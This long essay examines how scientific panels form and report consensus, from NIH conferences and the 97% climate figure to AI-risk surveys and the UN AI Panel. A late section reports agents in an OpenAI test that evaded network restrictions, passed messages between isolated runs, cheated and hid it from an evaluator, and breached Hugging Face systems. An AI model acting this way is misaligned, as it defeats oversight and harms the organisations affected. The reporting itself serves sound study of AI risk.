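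Miriam Solomon argues, in Miller's summary, that NIH usually held its consensus conferences at the wrong time. She considers a consensus statement premature when the evidence is insufficient, redundant when the evidence is clear, and useful only in between, when there is enough evidence but people have yet to see what it shows. NIH held its conference on the bacterium that causes ulcers in 1994, ten years after Barry Marshall infected himself with it. By then most researchers in the field were convinced, but many doctors were not, so the conference could still help to spread the news. Markle and Chubin (1987), in *Consensus Development in Biomedicine*, had criticised the conferences more harshly, arguing that they contained controversies without resolving them and gave uncertain science the stamp of official agreement.

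Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues interviewed scientists and studied past assessments of acid rain, ozone loss and sea-level rise for *Discerning Experts* (2019). They observed pressure on assessors to deliver a single message. That pressure can lead a panel to leave out what it disagrees about, as when the IPCC's 2007 forecast of sea-level rise omitted the ice processes its authors could not agree on. Panel members may also go along with a text they doubt. Beatty (2018), in *Consensus*, notes that under the IPCC's no-objection procedure, readers cannot tell whether members supported a text or just did not object to it.

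Claiming a consensus that turns out not to exist can damage trust. Mills (2021) complains in *Manufacturing Consensus* that the public heard for more than a year that scientists agreed the COVID-19 virus had a natural origin, when they had never agreed. The published evidence did favour a natural origin, but people who had been told the question was closed had reason to feel misled when the US government opened an investigation into it.

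### The case for a single statement

Visible disagreement also has drawbacks. In *Minority Reports*, Dang (2023) cites evidence that even modest scientific dissent reduces public support for environmental policy. The tobacco companies understood this when they told newspaper readers that the authorities did not agree. A panel that published forty separate opinions would also leave each minister to weigh them, which is the panel's job.

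Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel defend NIH's conferences against Solomon on similar grounds. They argue that a panel can answer questions on the border between science and policy that ordinary research does not raise. For instance, a trial may show that a drug works without settling which patients should get it. The panel can also explain the reasoning behind its answer, which a count of studies or opinions cannot do.

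These are good reasons for a panel to state clearly what its members agree on, but they do not justify hiding where members disagree. Beatty and Alfred Moore suggest that members need only agree that the deliberation was adequate and that the result can stand as the group's position. Dissenters could then accept the result and still say openly that they think it is wrong. Miller questions how realistic this is, but courts with several judges do something similar.

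### Ways to record dissent

The US Supreme Court publishes dissenting opinions beside its rulings, and NIH's panels were also allowed to publish dissent. Only three of their more than 160 reports had a minority report. Dang takes this as evidence that allowing dissent does not lead to a lot of it. It might also mean that members felt pressure to agree, especially with a few hours left to finish the text.

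The Many Smiles Collaboration, a psychology project involving 21 laboratories, planned for dissent. To test whether facial expressions influence emotions, it recruited supporters and critics of the idea, as well as people with no strong opinion. The organisers promised that anyone who still disagreed at the end could publish a dissent alongside the main paper. After collecting data from nearly 4,000 people, the group found that posing a smile could make people feel happier. Nobody needed to write a dissent, because the remaining disagreements fit in the main text. Members said the promise had reassured them that they would get credit for their work even if they disagreed with the result.

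The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, whom Dang cites, argues that allowing minority reports also makes a committee more careful not to overstate its case, because a member can point out the exaggeration in public. The main danger is that an industry gets a sympathetic member onto the panel and then advertises that member's dissent. Dang would require dissenters to sign their reports, and admits that minority reports may not suit a group that special interests have already captured. Signatures would be more useful with a public database of interests, where readers could look up who had paid the dissenter.

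Recorded votes are one of the easier ways to document dissent. Advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration vote in public on questions about new drugs, and members explain their votes. Members used to vote in turn, but the agency switched to simultaneous voting so that they would not follow whoever went first. A vote shows how a panel divided, as with WHO's committee on mpox, but it forces uncertain members to choose a side.

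American intelligence agencies reduced that problem in August 2021 by stating a level of confidence with each opinion on the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. One agency leaned towards a laboratory accident, with moderate confidence, and three did not choose between the two explanations. Readers learned much more from this than they would have from a majority verdict.

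When panel members estimate a quantity, the panel can publish the range of their estimates or, as Morgan recommends, each estimate separately. The geneticists of 1956 could have printed their estimates next to the limit of 10 roentgens. Readers would have seen that experts who disagreed about the size of the harm still supported the same limit, which might have made the recommendation more convincing.

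When experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence, organisers can have opposing teams review it. Team members should actually hold the views they defend. *Disagreement and the Ethics of Belief* describes research in which groups whose members really disagreed performed better than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. But two teams can make a lopsided dispute look even. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, proposed a "red team, blue team" debate on climate science, which never took place. Equal teams would have suggested that climate scientists were evenly divided over whether humans were warming the planet, when the great majority agreed that they were. To be fair, the organisers would have had to tell the audience how many experts held each view.

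## Measuring how far experts agree

Researchers measure expert agreement by counting the papers that support or reject a claim, or by surveying the people who work on the subject. Campaigners often point to the signatures under a public statement. A paper count measures what experts have published, where colleagues can criticize it, but most papers never mention the claim. A survey can reach people who have never published an opinion, but its result depends on who replies and how the question is worded. A signature count shows only the minimum number of people willing to endorse the text in public.

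### What the 97% figure counts

The best-known count of expert agreement concerns climate change. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues read the abstracts of 11,944 papers, published between 1991 and 2011, that matched a search for "global warming" or "global climate change". They sorted the abstracts by whether they attributed the warming to humans.

| Position in the abstract | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those taking a position |
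|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses human-caused warming | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Rejects it | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% | |

It is wrong to say that 97% of climate papers endorse human-caused warming, because two-thirds of the abstracts took no position. Critics argued that the honest figure was 33%. Cook and colleagues replied that scientists seldom restate what their readers already accept, just as astronomers do not say in each abstract that the Earth orbits the Sun. They also had some evidence that the abstracts without a position did not hide dissent. They asked the papers' authors to rate their own work, and 1,200 of them rated 2,142 papers. These ratings covered the whole paper, not just the abstract. The share without a position fell from 66% to 36%, and 97.2% of the remaining papers endorsed human-caused warming. The self-ratings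 also help address the worry that the people who rated the abstracts may have been biased, since they were volunteers from a website that rebuts climate sceptics.

A better objection is that only 64 abstracts stated explicitly that humans had caused most of the warming, and 2,910 of the 3,896 endorsements were implied. The count is good evidence that climate researchers accept a human influence on temperature, but much weaker evidence about how large they think that influence is. It does not measure how dangerous they expect the warming to be.

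Mark Lynas and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2021 with a random sample of 3,000 papers published since 2012. Of the papers about climate, 892 endorsed human-caused warming, 4 were sceptical and 1,822 took no position. Leaving out the papers that took no position, as Cook did, gives 99.6% agreement, and counting them as acceptance gives 99.9%.

Surveys find similar levels of agreement, but their results depend more on whom the researchers ask. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked 3,146 earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Overall, 82% said yes, compared with 75 of the 77 (97%) who specialised in climate and published mostly on climate change.

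### How much agreement is enough

The philosopher Peter Vickers proposed a threshold in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). He thinks people can treat a claim as settled for good if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact, without hedging, and if those scientists form a large, international and diverse community. The 95% figure is a judgment. The old consensus that acid caused stomach ulcers is a possible counterexample, since a poll of specialists in 1975 might well have found 95% agreement. Vickers could answer that many of them would have called acid the best explanation and not an established fact, but no one ran a poll that could confirm this.

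It is also hard to show that a field has reached 95%. If a share *r* of the people invited to a survey reply, and a share *a* of those agree, then agreement among everyone invited could lie anywhere between

$$ra \quad \text{and} \quad ra + (1-r)$$

If 15% of the experts invited to a survey respond and 97% of those agree, the share of all invited experts who agree could be anywhere from 15% to 99.6%. To narrow that range, the organisers need reason to believe that the experts who didn't respond think like those who did. Vickers and his colleagues have tested a way to raise response rates, in which someone at each scientist's own institution sends them a single question.

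Telling the public about a consensus has a modest effect. In 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published a test of this on 10,527 people in 27 countries. People who read that 97% of climate scientists agreed raised their own estimates of the agreement. They also became slightly more likely to believe in climate change and to worry about it, but no more likely to support public action. This would make sense if views on policy depend mostly on other things, such as cost and politics.

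### Asking AI researchers about extinction

Counting papers is a poor way to measure agreement about the risks of advanced AI, because much of the dispute is about machines that nobody has built yet, and someone writing about image recognition has no reason to mention human extinction. Researchers have therefore relied on surveys, and for years most people quoted the same one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey ran in autumn 2023, and 15% of those contacted took part. Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

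| What causes the catastrophe | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The question about losing control of AI drew higher estimates than the question about AI advances causing a catastrophe, as it had in the 2022 survey. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe and so cannot be more likely. People probably judge an event more likely when they are given a mechanism, because that makes it easier to imagine. The means are also about two to three times the medians, because a minority gave very high numbers. A journalist could therefore report 5% or 16% from the same answers, depending on whether they use the median or the mean.

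Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of timing. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. As Grace and colleagues point out, an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question's wording. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events.

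Critics also suspected that worried researchers had been more likely to reply. This kind of self-selection does happen elsewhere. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the first question to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey, defends its method in its *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid respondents, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. The best evidence against the critics' suspicion is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This makes it unlikely that campaigners produced the result, but it does not make 5% a good forecast, since people who have barely considered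 a question may pick 5% simply to indicate that something is unlikely but possible.

The survey's 5% figure is now dated, because it reflects opinions that researchers gave a year after the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it said the results were still to come.

### Why they disagree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tested whether argument would bring experts closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited 169 people, some of them specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate, and the rest "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests to predict world events. They exchanged arguments for months and were rewarded for persuading each other. At the end the median AI specialist still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by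 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

The institute then tried a smaller and more intense version, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues describe it in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The 22 participants split into a concerned group, whose median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and a sceptical group, whose median was 0.12%. They looked for "cruxes", events in the next few years that would change somebody's mind. They expected one of the best cruxes they found to close only about 5% of the gap, or one of the roughly 20 percentage points between the groups. Neither group moved much towards the other.

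But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including big falls in population or well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute was about how soon the danger would arrive and how likely people were to deal with it before then.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Their answers formed two clusters. One group regarded AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other group saw future AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected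 advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

People in the "tool" cluster also knew less about research on AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the argument that staying switched on and gaining resources are useful to a system with almost any goal. Field suggests that some people are sceptical because they haven't encountered such arguments. His data support this only weakly, as the correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The influence may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. When Field gave his respondents short articles to read, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, their opinions hardly changed.

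### Newer panels and their numbers

Two larger projects have since produced new estimates. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues ran from September to November 2025 and covered 24 kinds of risk. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 79% completed all three rounds. Most specialized in AI risk, whereas the 2023 survey had asked AI researchers in general. For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel's average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe within five years was at least 10%, assuming companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. It fell to 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic" countermeasures.

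These numbers sound far more alarming than 5%, but much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe, which could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale. An expert could give a high probability while thinking mainly of financial losses. The figures are also averages, which a few very worried people can raise.

Saeri and colleagues did not test these probabilities for consensus, so it would be wrong to report that experts agree on a 10% risk. The interval around the highest estimate, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the study measured the average, not how close the experts were to each other. When each panellist chose their three greatest concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

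The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has done the most to replace the 2023 survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The experts make new forecasts every month, so readers can see how opinions change. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute can also score the forecasts later, which nobody can do with a probability of extinction.

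A panel surveyed repeatedly can still be asked badly worded questions. LEAP's first report gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the institute had asked experts to predict how panel members would describe the state of AI in 2030. A forecast that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is different from a 23% probability that progress will be rapid. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), readers spotted the mistake and the institute corrected the report.

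In May and June 2026, the panel answered questions about harm for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The table shows some of these answers beside the earlier ones.

| Study | Event | By | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, AI specialists | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | The same | 2100 | 0.38% |
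| 2023 survey | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| 2025 Delphi study | Dangerous capabilities cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| LEAP 2026, slow AI progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP 2026, rapid AI progress | The same | 2100 | 10% |
| LEAP 2026 | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event | 2050 | 62% |

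All the figures except the Delphi one are medians. Quoting one row as "what experts think" can make experts look complacent or terrified. Most of the differences between the rows come from the event, the deadline and the people asked, and one person could hold several of these opinions without contradiction.

### Forecasts checked against events

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%,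 and the superforecasters 9.7%. The participants expected much faster progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than has occurred, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

Later forecasts have erred in the same direction. The researchers surveyed in 2023 thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Two organisations that maintain proof-checking software endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

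LEAP's experts came closer, with a median probability of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040, but only about 20% by 2030. That question is still formally unresolved because it depends on the Clay Institute's rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication in a qualifying outlet. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of code without a paper, so the two years may not have started. Some of the panel's caution may have been about these rules, which is a good reason to check how a question resolves before calling the forecast wrong.

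Panellists have also underestimated how fast AI will improve in the near term. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, in hours of expert human work. In the spring of 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In the same survey, experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.

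Accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so the results do not show that the more worried experts are right. However, LEAP's median expert thinks a catastrophe this century is five times as likely if AI progress is rapid as if it is slow. If these experts keep underestimating progress, then by their own reasoning they are probably underestimating the danger too.

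### What signatures can show

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A few such names were enough to refute a common belief of the time, that nobody who understood AI took the risk of extinction seriously.

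The statement cannot show what share of experts agree, because nobody knows how many people read it and declined to sign, and there is no way to sign against it. Climate sceptics exploited this limitation with the Oregon Petition, which collected more than 31,000 signatures from Americans with science degrees who rejected the case for limiting greenhouse gases. The United States has more than ten million science graduates, so the signatories were about 0.3% of those eligible. The organisers themselves classified 39 of the signatories as climatologists.

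A short text also attracts signatures by leaving things out, as the Cairo population document did. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign the 2023 statement. They could also disagree about what to do, since the statement contains no policy proposal.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, is more specific. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their signatures deserve some extra weight because many signers can see systems that their employers have not released, and because people who earn their living from AI progress have a financial reason not to ask for ways to slow it. But the signers also share employers, colleagues and internal evidence, so their signatures are far weaker evidence than 1,100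 independent judgments would be. Some may also want the tools to exist but hope never to use them. A confidential survey of all the staff at these companies would reveal much more.

### What AI experts agree on, and who counts as one

No claim about AI risk in these surveys comes near Vickers's 95%, though several have large majorities. In 2023, 82% of researchers thought it likely or very likely that some leading AI systems of 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, 86% thought falsehoods spread by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, because a risk can be overstated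 and still deserve concern.

The Delphi panel tested for consensus on who should deal with the risks. An answer counted as consensus if at least 90% of ratings fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% fell on the median itself. For most risks, the panel agreed that the developers of general-purpose AI were highly or primarily responsible. This is partly a moral judgment, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, so more data might not persuade someone who rejects it.

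Experts disagree most about the size and timing of the danger. In LEAP's first surveys, about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. They also disagree about what to do. In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. In the terms used for chemicals, most experts accept that advanced AI is a hazard but disagree about how large the risk is.

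Whether a majority exists can depend on whom the organisers count as experts. Field's survey asked people how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Among earth scientists, too, the specialists were the most convinced, and most people sensibly defer to them. Deferring to AI safety researchers is harder, because many people enter that field out of worry about the risks. The survey also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, which funded the study.

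People who build AI know the technology but may never have studied how it could cause a disaster. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, but they were the most mistaken about recent progress. No one group has all the relevant skills, so a survey should report each group's answers separately to show whether they differ. On many questions they no longer differ much. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. In 2026 the superforecasters put the probability of a major harmful event caused by AI at 70%, slightly higher than the experts' 62%.

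## The panels that now assess AI

Two international panels now assess advanced AI. Their members have to show their evidence and agree on wording, which experts answering a survey don't have to do. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit that Britain held in 2023. He also co-chairs the UN AI Panel, which first met in March 2026. Unlike the IPCC, neither panel needs governments to approve its wording.

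### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the Safety Report at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The IPCC inspired it, according to Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal*. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before another summit in the series.

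More than 30 people wrote the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Most work at universities, think tanks or small research organisations, and none listed an AI developer as an employer. One of the writers, Rishi Bommasani, had classed the first edition as a synthesis rather than a consensus. The 24 senior advisers hold very different views of the danger. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive gradually.

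Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. A full draft then went to the senior advisers, civil-society groups, 18 companies (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and an Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine countries (including China), the European Union, the UN and the OECD nominated the panel's members. The United States nominated a member for the first edition but is not on the list for the second.

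The Safety Report's advisory panel gave "technical feedback only", and its writers had "full discretion" over the content. A government could object to a sentence but could not hold up the whole text to get it removed, as delegates in Berlin did with the emissions charts. The drawback is that no government has agreed to anything in the report, so any of them can disown it without embarrassment.

The writers have not fully committed themselves to the text either. A disclaimer states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or the governments that supported the work. The text can still be a consensus in Miller's sense, but a reader cannot tell which parts any contributor or government doubted.

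Bengio's other roles matter more because he has "ultimate responsibility" for the Safety Report. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat together with Mila, the Quebec research institute that he founded. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that in April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila without competition, and cited its "unique relationship" with Bengio as the first reason. Bengio has also joined the advisory board of a funding programme that supports a project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may be acceptable by itself, but asks who checks the combination. The overlap doesn't show that the Safety Report is biased, but an outsider who suspects bias will want an answer.

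The second edition covers less than the first. It leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, and concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. The writers narrowed the scope partly to avoid duplicating the UN AI Panel's work. They also added forecasts and scenarios that draw on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

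A yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly, so the team published two short "key updates" between editions, on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards that November. Even so, the February edition began to go out of date within months. In it, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably finish some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had measured a model that could handle jobs about six times as long.

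Their warning about testing has held up better. They found that models had become more likely to detect when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers might miss a dangerous ability before release. At the New Delhi summit on 20 February, Bengio named the rapid rise of agents as a key new risk, because agents can run for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with each other while people watch less closely. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises the session.

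### Putting doubt into words

Because no government bargains over the text, the writers can report disagreement openly. The first edition reported that opinion on loss of control varied "greatly". Some experts considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because the harm would be so severe, according to the extract in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. The passage shows how wide the disagreement is, but not how many experts hold each view or what evidence divides them.

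In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues treat the pace of progress similarly. They call it "plausible" that progress up to 2030 could slow or stop, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically. They say a slowdown could come from shortages of data or energy, for example, and an acceleration from AI that speeds up AI research. But unlike the IPCC's "likely", "plausible" has no defined probability, so it could mean a 5% chance or a 60% one. That difference matters to a minister deciding how much to spend on preparations.

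For harms that have already happened, the writers distinguish whether a harm occurs from how often it occurs. They consider it well documented that people use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who did not consent, but say there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are.

They write that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing "could not rule out the possibility" that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The quoted words describe the limits of the tests, but a hurried reader could take them as a finding that the models do help.

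### Forty members from 2,600 candidates

The UN AI Panel has a wider task and a more formal mandate. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The panel covers only non-military AI. It must review existing research on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts, and issue one report a year that informs policy without prescribing it. It may also publish thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary.

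Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish these declarations.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for candidates for the UN AI Panel in the autumn of 2025, according to the panel's FAQ. Three UN bodies reviewed the applicants, and Secretary-General António Guterres put forward a single list of 19 women and 21 men.

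On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed all 40 members of the AI panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states recorded no vote. Ukraine objected to the Russian member because it considered the member's close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, a possible conflict of interest.

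The American delegation called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It also refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The panel cannot make or enforce rules, so it would not take any authority from the United States. The complaint about selection is stronger, because the Assembly could only accept or reject the whole list. Two Americans, both academics, serve on the panel anyway.

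After the vote, the British delegate urged the panel's members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures. The resolution has no rules on these matters. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. A plenary of member governments decides the IPCC's rules, but the UN AI Panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to devise the panel's rules themselves. The panel's 40 members meet mostly online, and most have little experience of the UN.

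### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, in time for a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva the following week. The report covers seven subjects, including the science of AI, the economy, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do.

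The panel describes the text as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (presumably they meant "unanimous"). The COVID-19 Delphi study set a threshold for consensus, but this panel does not, so a reader cannot tell whether 39 members supported a finding or 25.

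The panel gives examples of questions on which it cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions. They include:

- whether the time that AI saves on individual tasks will add up to faster growth for a whole economy;
- what AI will do to the labour market, since economies have created new kinds of work before, but not always good work or work for everyone;
- how far AI raises the risk that terrorists or other private groups will use biological or chemical weapons. Studies show that it is lowering the expertise they need, but the actual extent of the danger is unknown.

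The panel reports disagreement about the economy well. It cites one forecast that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also cites an American study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, and Danish data that show almost no effect. To explain the contrast, it suggests that the same technology may have different effects under different institutions.

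The main passage on loss of control is much less balanced. The panel states that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that existing oversight cannot manage it adequately. The passage doesn't mention that surveys of AI researchers have found that experts disagree.

Four months is very little time to produce a report with several hundred references, and parts of this one look rushed. The executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new "compared to 1945". The underlying chapter gives a figure of roughly 60%, counted from 1940 and only for the United States. The error is harmless, but an outside reviewer comparing the two passages would probably have caught it.

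The panel's members reviewed published research, which was their task under the resolution, and did not run new checks on it. Amandeep Gill, the UN envoy whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, overstated this work in a UN press release when he described the panel's account of AI's unequal effects as "independently verified".

### The breach of Hugging Face

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covers an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, when the company was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents acted without a human directing their individual steps. They got around restrictions on their network access and passed messages between test runs that were supposed to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also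 broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download.

The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and it found no sign of tampering with its public models. An outside expert told the magazine that better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up. He also expected people to look back on the breach as a turning point for AI safety, because a failed test had affected real systems.

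The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

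The panel also found that more capable systems may be better at spotting loopholes and concealing what they do. Stopping these agents therefore does not prove that people could stop stronger ones. The panel traced the behaviour to training, which can reward a system for a high score even if the system cheated to get it.

The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, which is sensible because one incident can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. The panel added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI will stay controllable. By the panel's definition, the agents escaped their constraints, but people stopped them. The incident fits the Safety Report's February judgment that existing systems lacked the abilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant ways.

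The press release is less restrained than the brief. It contains the sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", with no qualification. Journalists are more likely to read a two-page press release than the brief, so the public may hear a firmer finding than the panel made.

The panel published the brief on 21 September as an "advance unedited version", while world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. This made the brief timely but meant it was checked less thoroughly. Oweke had warned in June that the briefs would get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel has promised to post updated versions and list the earlier ones on the same page, so readers can see what it corrects.

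### Criticisms and replies

In July, Tucker and colleagues published the fullest critique of the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the critique does not oppose having one. They complained that the preliminary report smooths over disagreement, although the panel's mandate is to document it. They asked the panel to publish how it reaches conclusions, what level of support it counts as consensus and how it handles minority views.

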